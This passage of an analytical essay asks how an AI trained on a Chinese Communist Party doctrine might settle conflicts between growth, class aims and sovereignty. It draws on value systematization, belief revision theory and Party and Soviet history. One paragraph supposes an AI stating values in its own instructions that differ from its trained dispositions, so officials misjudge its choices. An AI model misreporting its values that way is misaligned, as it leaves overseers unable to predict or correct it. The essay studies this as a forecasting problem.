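| F | 5 | 5 | **9** | 6 |

An AI that cared about productive development would choose A, and one that cared about national strength would choose F. But B serves both the growth and class aims better than F does, so lexical priority, a weighted sum and Nash bargaining would never select F while B was available. Systematization can therefore produce a policy that serves both original commitments worse than an available alternative.

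Whether an AI would go that far depends on what Ngo sees as a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, meaning the preservation of the values and goals the agent already has. Training seems to push both ways. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and developers often strengthen that tendency because it helps models handle new tasks. But training changes a network gradually, and developers have reasons to prefer models whose basic values don't shift suddenly. An AI might also systematize its values by thinking about a hard case, if later training reinforced its conclusions.

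How simple a goal is also depends on the concepts the AI already uses. National strength would be a simple goal for a model that learned from official speeches that mention it constantly, but perhaps not for one that learned mainly from labour law.

The process can also work in reverse, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. If an AI values resources in general but its later training involves only money, it may end up valuing only money. Similarly, an AI might start with broad class aims, encounter them in training only as disputes about minimum wages, and come to care only about minimum wages.

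The two processes could also combine to eliminate a commitment. Ngo imagines an agent that brings all but one of its values under a single broad value. The remaining value then adds a disproportionate amount of complexity, so the agent may lose it. If growth, technology and defence all fitted under national strength but class aims didn't, the agent could lose its class aims without ever concluding that they were wrong.

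### Objections to systematization

Several readers of Ngo's essay doubted that an agent would do this. One commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake would switch to valuing W, when it could use W as a shortcut and regularly check the results against X, Y and Z. An AI that checked would reject F because it was worse than B for both growth and workers. The commenter thinks that people drift towards broad values because they forget which of their goals were only means to others, and that an ideal agent wouldn't forget.

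Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to check against. Someone with two conflicting moral rules has no procedure for choosing between them, and may not even know exactly what counts as breaking one. A broader value provides answers, and Ngo expects capable systems to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. Both sides seem partly right. Checking works well in the table, where every policy has a definite score. But the Party's constitution doesn't specify what class struggle requires in a particular industry, so an AI checking a policy against that sentence might learn very little.

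Another commenter asked why the conflict needs fixing, since people often go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment. If the AI did this, it would in effect be following the framing rule and would run the same risk of exploitation.

The AI could also keep adding rules for particular cases and never need a broader value. A third commenter compared this to chess, where experts gradually learn when each general principle doesn't apply.

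The AI might instead only appear to have changed. Another commenter argued that a simple statement of someone's values describes those values without changing them. An AI might write in its own instructions that it serves national strength while the dispositions it learned in training still favoured B over F, so officials who read only the instructions would expect the wrong policy.

An agent can also simplify its values without finding a broader one. The first commenter pointed out that if one value is always outweighed, the agent can delete it to save effort. With a weight of 0.8 on growth, for example, the AI ranks the policies A, B, D, as it would by growth alone. Deleting its class aims would leave that ranking unchanged, but it could change the AI's choice when a new policy was proposed. If the new policy scored (9, 6), the old weights would give it 8.4 and A only 8, but without class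 aims the AI would choose A.

Ngo accepts that value systematization is very speculative. People mostly systematize their moral values and rarely feel the need to do the same with their taste in food. Ngo suspects that AIs may systematize their values less than people do.

### Keeping both under a standing compromise

Conflicting goals might also last. In *Coalitional agency*, a later essay, Ngo suggests treating an agent's goals as members of a coalition that keep to a long-term bargain. The wish to systematize is just another member and doesn't automatically override the rest. A goal that gained influence early may keep it, even after other parts of the agent have become much more capable. Ngo's examples include adults who still respect some of their childhood wishes, and the United States, which has balanced states' rights against central power since its founding.

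The essay acknowledges weaknesses in this idea. The idea assumes that goals inside an AI can act strategically to protect themselves, which is more speculative than assuming that the AI as a whole can. It also assumes that an AI has some control over how training changes it. It is unclear what would make the bargain binding, since a later version of the AI might see an old promise as a damaging mistake. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its earlier promises has less reason to expect its later self to keep its current ones.

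A standing compromise within a doctrine might give each commitment its own area. The Party could choose the best policy for growth in half of the country's industries and the best policy for class aims in the other half, much as it already divides the roles of markets and government by sector. If the industries were alike, half would get policy A and half policy D, with average scores of 5.5 for growth and 5 for class aims. Policy B everywhere would be better for both commitments, scoring 6 on each.

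The division could still be worthwhile if the industries differed. For example, if growth mattered most in electronics and working conditions mattered most in mining, private-led electronics and state-led mining might serve both commitments better than a mixed policy in each. A division is also easier to check, because officials can see which industries fall on which side but can't see a weight of 0.5. But the result would depend heavily on where the first boundary was drawn. Ngo expects the goals of such agents to be highly sensitive to where they started, so two AIs with the same doctrine could keep both commitments but run very different economies.

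## What could help to predict which commitment gives way

Two AIs with the same doctrine could resolve its conflicts differently, so a forecast depends on which commitments each AI would be slowest to give up. Logicians call a commitment's resistance to being given up its *entrenchment*. The term comes from the theory of belief revision, which studies how an agent should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces the dominant version of the theory to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where someone applying the law may have to ignore one of two conflicting norms, so applying the theory to a political doctrine isn't far-fetched. However, researchers who apply it to norms have had to modify it considerably.

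Suppose an AI believes p, that the market should decide investment in an industry, and q, that no worker in the industry should lose out. If it learns that it can't have both, it has to give up "p and q", but logic doesn't determine which half should go. Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed in 1988 that the agent should rank its beliefs by how useful they are in reasoning and give up the least useful first. Apart from truths of logic, which an agent never gives up, their rule is that an agent giving up a belief r keeps another belief s only if

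"r or s" is more entrenched than r.

In the example, r is "p and q". To find out whether the AI keeps p, we put p in place of s, and "r or s" becomes "p and q, or p", which is equivalent to p. A combined belief is only as entrenched as the less entrenched of its parts. The AI therefore keeps whichever of p and q is more entrenched, and gives up both if they are equally entrenched.

A similar rule could determine which preference the AI drops from the cycle among the private-led policy A, the mixed policy B and the state-led policy D. If one preference is less entrenched than the other two, the AI gives it up and the cycle becomes a ranking. If its preferences for D over A and for B over D are tied as the least entrenched, it gives up both and keeps only its preference for A over B. It then has no view on how D compares with A or B.

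The standard theory assumes that an agent can compare any two beliefs for entrenchment, or how reluctant it is to give them up. In 1991 Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz dropped that assumption. Without it, the theory allows several outcomes and doesn't determine which one occurs. Similarly, if a doctrine doesn't rank its commitments, an observer can't tell from the doctrine which one will give way.

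An observer can't infer the ranking from an agent's current beliefs either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob doesn't.

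Two AIs that both recite Deng's position on markets could differ in the same way if just one of them values markets purely as a means to socialism.

Gärdenfors suggests that beliefs that explain a lot, such as laws of nature, are usually more entrenched than beliefs about single facts, and so should outlast them. By analogy, an AI might give up a particular wage rule before it gave up class aims in general. But this doesn't help when two commitments as broad as growth and class aims conflict. An observer would then have to look for a ranking in the doctrine itself or in the Party's past decisions.

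### Mao's method for ranking contradictions

Chinese Marxism has a method for deciding what comes first, which Mao Zedong set out in the 1937 essay *On Contradiction*. Mao argued that any complex process contains many contradictions, but at each stage "there is only one principal contradiction", which determines or influences the rest. Mao claimed that once people grasp it, they can readily solve all the other problems.

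Mao wrote that the principal contradiction changes with the situation. When a foreign power invades a country such as China, most of the country's classes can unite against the invader, and the conflicts between them become secondary. When foreign powers instead rule through an alliance with the local elite, the internal conflicts intensify again. Mao was writing as Japan was invading China, and he used this argument to explain why the Communists were cooperating with the Nationalists, whom they had been fighting for ten years.

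Mao used "contradiction" to mean opposed forces in the world, such as workers and capitalists, rather than an inconsistency in someone's preferences, and he believed that such oppositions run through everything. An AI that absorbed this view might see nothing wrong with a doctrine that contains a lasting conflict between growth and class aims. It would focus on working out which of the two matters more at present.

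The method can help forecast which commitment takes priority only after an analyst has identified the principal contradiction. Class aims come first if that contradiction is between workers and capitalists, while growth comes first if it is between what people need and what the economy can produce. Mao's instructions for identifying it are to study the situation closely, or "the concrete analysis of concrete conditions", a phrase borrowed from Lenin, and two analysts who followed them faithfully could reach different answers.

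### How the Party filled in the blank

The Party has changed its answer several times since it came to power in 1949.

| Date | Principal contradiction within China | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1950s | Working class against bourgeoisie | The Party had won the civil war and redistributed land |
| 1956 | People's needs against an economy and culture that fell short of them | The state had taken over most private industry |
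| 1957 | Proletariat against bourgeoisie | Critics had attacked the Party |
| 1981 | Growing material and cultural needs against backward production | Mao had died, and the Party had rejected the Cultural Revolution |
| 2017 | Growing needs for a better life against unbalanced and inadequate development | Incomes had risen for decades |

The 1956 change came at the Party's Eighth National Congress. According to China Daily's *The 8th National Congress* (2010), the delegates concluded that China had basically established socialism, so the conflict between proletariat and bourgeoisie was no longer the principal one. The nation's main task was now to develop production.

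That ranking lasted about a year. In the spring of 1957 the Party invited criticism and received more than its leaders wanted. According to *Talk in the Enlarged Third Plenary Session of the 8th Central Committee* (1957), a transcript that Red Guards published in 1969, Mao told senior officials on 7 October that the congress hadn't been wrong to call the class conflict fundamentally resolved, but that this didn't mean it was completely resolved. He attributed the new emphasis on class to the critics, "because they wanted to rebel". Two days later, in *Be Activists in Promoting the Revolution* (1957), he called the conflict between proletariat and bourgeoisie "undoubtedly the principal contradiction" and the congress's wording about an advanced socialist system and backward productive forces "incorrect".

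The ranking that Party leaders used wasn't always the one they published, so an outsider who read only published texts would have been slow to notice the change. In the first speech, Mao proposed keeping the new ranking out of the newspapers for a time, because announcing it suddenly might disrupt the campaign then under way. In the second, he revealed that Party leaders had already agreed in 1949 that class conflict would come first after victory. They hadn't mentioned that statement publicly afterwards, but had acted on it ever since.

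Mao extended the argument in 1962, claiming that the bourgeoisie would survive throughout the socialist period and produce traitors inside the Party. This claim became part of the case for the Cultural Revolution, the 1966–1976 campaign against supposed capitalists in the Party. In December 1978 the Party's leaders dropped the slogan "Take class struggle as the key link" and made modernization the focus of their work. The CCP Central Committee's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981) declared that the 1956 line had been correct. The Party again defined the principal contradiction as one between people's needs and weak production.

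The Party changed the wording again at its Nineteenth Congress in October 2017. The new formula keeps people's needs on one side, but the other side is now development that is both unbalanced and inadequate. This might lead an AI to give more weight to how growth is shared, though it doesn't restore class struggle to first place. The CCP Central Committee's *Resolution on the Major Achievements and Historical Experience of the Party* (2021) affirmed that the main conclusions of the 1981 resolution were still valid.

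It matters whether the Party presented a change as correcting a mistake, which belief revision theory calls *revision*, or as responding to new circumstances, which it calls *updating*. In 1956 and 2017 the Party updated, announcing that China itself had changed. Mao in 1957 and the Central Committee in 1981 revised, declaring an earlier ranking wrong. An AI that learned the 1956 change as an update might restore class struggle to first place if a powerful capitalist class reappeared. If it also accepted the 1981 verdict that Mao had misread the situation, it would probably require much stronger evidence before restoring class struggle.

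### Opposite rankings from the same texts

The writings of Marx and Lenin did not change between 1956 and 1981, and both the officials who put class struggle first and those who put production first appealed to them. In the 1981 resolution, the CCP Central Committee conceded that the policies it was rejecting had seemed to have a "theoretical basis" in the Marxist classics. It blamed misunderstanding and dogmatic reading of these texts.

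One concerned pay. Marx had called equal pay for equal work a "bourgeois right" that would persist for a time under socialism, and some officials had concluded that the Party should restrict payment according to work. Yet the same resolution lists payment according to work among the achievements of Chinese socialism.

Another concerned small businesses. Officials had argued that small-scale production would create capitalism "daily and hourly" even after the socialist takeover of the economy, and they used that claim to justify harsh class policies in towns and villages. After 1978 the Party let family plots and village markets revive. In the Central Committee's account, officials who widened the class struggle had believed they were defending the purity of Marxism.

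The resolution isn't a neutral history, because its drafters had good reason to present the earlier reading as a mistake. Deng Xiaoping, whom the Party had dismissed from every post in 1976, was by then its most powerful leader. But the drafters' admission is more credible because it was awkward for them. They could more easily have claimed that nobody could honestly have found support for the Cultural Revolution in the classics.

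The Party was much more willing to reinterpret its founding authorities than to disown them. The Central Committee blamed Mao for the Cultural Revolution but kept Mao Zedong Thought as a guiding doctrine, arguing that his later theories were inconsistent with it. It also demoted class struggle without deleting it, whereas the Party later dropped proletarian internationalism from its constitution.

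This history suggests a rough order of how hard the commitments are to change. Party leadership and the names of the founding doctrines are hard to give up, the commitment to class struggle is easier to weaken than to remove, and the Party can change its top priority within a year. Even Party leadership wasn't always secure. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao encouraged attacks that paralysed many Party organizations. This order doesn't help much in predicting whether growth or class aims would give way today, except that the Party has put growth first for nearly half a century.

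### A Soviet precedent on sovereignty

The clearest precedent for a conflict between sovereignty and internationalism comes from the Soviet Union. In August 1968 Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, whose Communist leaders had relaxed censorship and promised other reforms. On 26 September the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda* published Sergei Kovalev's justification of the invasion. Kovalev argued that each socialist country was free to choose its own path, but that its decisions must not harm socialism at home or the basic interests of other socialist countries. He held that legal norms, including those on sovereignty, had to give way to the needs of the class struggle.

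The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made a similar argument to a congress of Polish Communists in Warsaw that November. He insisted that socialist states respected every country's sovereignty and opposed interference, but said that if hostile forces tried to restore capitalism in a socialist country, this concerned all socialist countries. Western commentators named this claim the Brezhnev Doctrine.

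Both statements kept the word "sovereignty". Kovalev argued that in Czechoslovakia a merely formal right of self-determination would have served the people's enemies. This argument made the invasion look like a defence of the country's real independence. An AI could resolve a conflict in the same way, by redefining the losing commitment so that it no longer conflicted with the other. A forecast should therefore predict a decision, such as whether the AI would recommend sending troops, because the AI may keep the wording of both commitments whatever it decides.

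The Soviet leadership stopped acting on the doctrine before disowning it. In December 1981, when the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Poland's government, Soviet leaders discussed whether to send troops. According to minutes of their 10 December meeting, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, opposed sending them even if Solidarity came to power, partly because economic sanctions would follow. The leaders did not announce a change of doctrine.

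Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, eventually made the change public. In a speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988, he described freedom of choice as a universal principle that allowed no exceptions. In Strasbourg in July 1989, he ruled out any attempt to limit the sovereignty of other states, including allies. That December, after most of the region's Communist governments had lost control, the Soviet Union and the four allies that had joined it in 1968 condemned the invasion as interference in Czechoslovakia's internal affairs.

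So within about twenty years, leaders of the same party, which claimed Lenin's authority, ranked the two commitments in opposite ways. An AI that pursued the Chinese doctrine couldn't simply copy either ranking. China condemned the 1968 invasion, but its leaders kept both commitments without ranking them. In a single paragraph of the 1981 resolution, the CCP Central Committee praised China both for upholding the principles of peaceful coexistence, which include non-interference, and for supporting oppressed nations' liberation struggles out of proletarian internationalism.

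### Whether an AI would follow these precedents

Mao put class struggle first in 1957 in response to critics, and Gorbachev changed Soviet doctrine after inheriting a weak economy and allies that were expensive to support. None of these changes was an attempt to make the doctrine coherent, for example by removing a cycle in the Party's preferences. In each case someone with authority over the doctrine announced the new reading, and officials who disagreed could lose their jobs or worse. Liu Shaoqi, who delivered the main report at the 1956 congress, died after persecution in the Cultural Revolution.

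Economic failure doesn't explain every change, either. According to the CCP Central Committee, 1957 was one of the best years for economic work since the founding of the People's Republic. After the Great Leap Forward, a rushed industrial and farming campaign that began in 1958, the economy failed badly and the leadership adopted more cautious economic policies. But Mao gave class struggle an even larger role in 1962, during the recovery. The failure had changed how the Party ran farms and factories, but not what it declared most important.

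An AI might inherit the doctrine without these pressures, such as the fear of a purge or the need to win over a rival faction. If it revised its goals to avoid waste or to simplify them, it might rank its commitments in a way that no faction had ever supported. The historical record is better evidence of which readings people have found acceptable than of what a coherence-seeking agent would choose.

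The precedents could still matter because an AI might learn from them. What it learned would depend on its training texts and on the pattern it inferred from them. A model trained mainly on official writing since 1978 would encounter texts that put production first almost every time. If its training also included the *People's Daily* of the 1960s, it would encounter many confident statements of the opposite view and might treat the order of priority as unsettled.

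The AI might instead learn that the current leader's ruling always prevails. Its most entrenched commitment would then be deference, and an observer could predict its choices from official announcements. This works only while there is an interpreter whose rulings are consistent. Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, tried to manage without a new ruling by promising to uphold "whatever policy decisions Chairman Mao made" and to follow Mao's every instruction. But Mao's instructions conflicted. In 1958, for instance, Mao had proposed making technical progress and construction the focus of the Party's work, and the CCP Central Committee later pointed out that the Cultural Revolution had condemned many principles that Mao had once supported. An AI that followed Hua's rule would still have to choose between Mao's conflicting instructions.

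Developers could also protect some commitments from revision. Makinson described a model called *screened revision*, in which an agent never gives up a core set of beliefs and rejects any new information that contradicts them. The Party has something like this core. In 1979 it named four principles that reform must not touch: the socialist road, the people's democratic dictatorship, Party leadership, and Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. If developers fixed these four in an AI's goals, an observer could predict fairly safely that the AI wouldn't recommend multiparty elections. Which industrial policy it would recommend would be harder to predict, because supporters of A, B and D could each claim that their policy kept to the socialist road.

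### How one settlement changes the next

An AI with several conflicts may settle them one at a time, and each settlement can affect the next. The logician Nayak argued in 1994 that a revision should produce a new entrenchment ranking as well as new beliefs, because the agent needs a ranking for its next revision. Logicians have proposed many ways to work out the new ranking and disagree widely about which are adequate.

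Suppose an AI gives growth an entrenchment of 6, class aims 5 and sovereignty 4. Growth conflicts with class aims over an investment plan that would raise output but hurt workers. Class aims conflict with sovereignty over a treaty that would let foreign inspectors check working conditions in factories. In each conflict, the AI follows the more entrenched commitment. That commitment then gains 2 points and the other loses 2, perhaps because developers train the next version of the AI on its past decisions. The numbers and the rule are illustrative.

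| Order | First decision | New values (growth, class aims, sovereignty) | Second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then treaty | Growth beats class aims, 6 to 5 | 8, 3, 4 | Sovereignty beats class aims, 4 to 3 |
| Treaty, then plan | Class aims beat sovereignty, 5 to 4 | 6, 7, 2 | Class aims beat growth, 7 to 6 |

Class aims lose both conflicts in one order and win both in the other. If the values had stayed fixed, growth would have won the same conflict in either order, and class aims would have won the other. The effect of order is therefore strongest when commitments start close together and each decision strongly influences later ones.

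Something similar happened in China in 1959. According to the CCP Central Committee, Mao and other leaders spent the first half of that year correcting the excesses of the Great Leap Forward. At a meeting in Lushan that summer, Mao turned on the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, and began a campaign against "Right opportunism" throughout the Party, which cut the corrections short. If the leaders had finished the corrections before the quarrel began, the Great Leap might have ended sooner.

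Reversing a decision may not restore the original commitments either. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. When a reliable source later confirms that Cleopatra had a child, the reader has no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Likewise, an AI might delete its class aims along with the detailed rules on wages and safety that supported them. If officials later told it to care about workers again, it might recover the general aim but none of the rules. An observer who knew only that the AI had dropped its class aims and taken them up again could easily overestimate how much it would do for workers.

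### What an observer would need to know

To forecast how an AI would resolve a doctrine's conflicts, an observer would need to know:

- the doctrine's priority clauses, and who can change or reinterpret them
- the rule by which the AI decides between commitments
- the weights it learned in training
- the fallback, if the AI treats its commitments as bargaining parties
- the order in which it will meet and settle its conflicts

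The doctrine supplies only the priority clauses, which may be out of date, as they were in the autumn of 1957. A model may also fail to follow them, especially when they go against its existing leanings, as Che and Wu found.

An observer can learn the decision rule and the weights only by testing the AI or knowing how it was trained. The three industrial policies show why this information is useful. Under a weighted sum, A wins if the weight on growth is above 0.6, D wins if it is below 4/9, and B wins in between. An observer who knew nothing about the weight might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose tests then showed that it was between 0.40 and 0.65.

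| What the observer knows | A wins | B wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weight unknown | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Weighted sum, weight between 0.40 and 0.65 | 20% | 62% | 18% |
| As above, but with a 50% chance that growth has lexical priority instead | 60% | 31% | 9% |

After the tests, B goes from the least likely policy to the most likely. But if there is an even chance that the AI always puts growth first instead of using weights, A becomes the most likely. Measuring the weights precisely is therefore of limited use until the observer knows which rule the AI follows. An observer could learn more from a few cases in which the possible rules lead to different choices, such as the earlier policy that scored 9.9 on growth and 10 on class aims.

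The fallback matters only if the AI bargains, and then it can decide the result, as when existing labour laws made D win instead of B. The observer would have to find out what the AI expects to happen if it recommends nothing, which may differ by province.

Developers could test whether the order of conflicts matters by giving the same conflicts to identical copies of the AI in different orders. If copies that saw the investment plan first ended up with the same priorities as copies that saw the treaty first, the observer could leave order out of the forecast. Otherwise, the observer would also need to know which ministry would consult the AI first.
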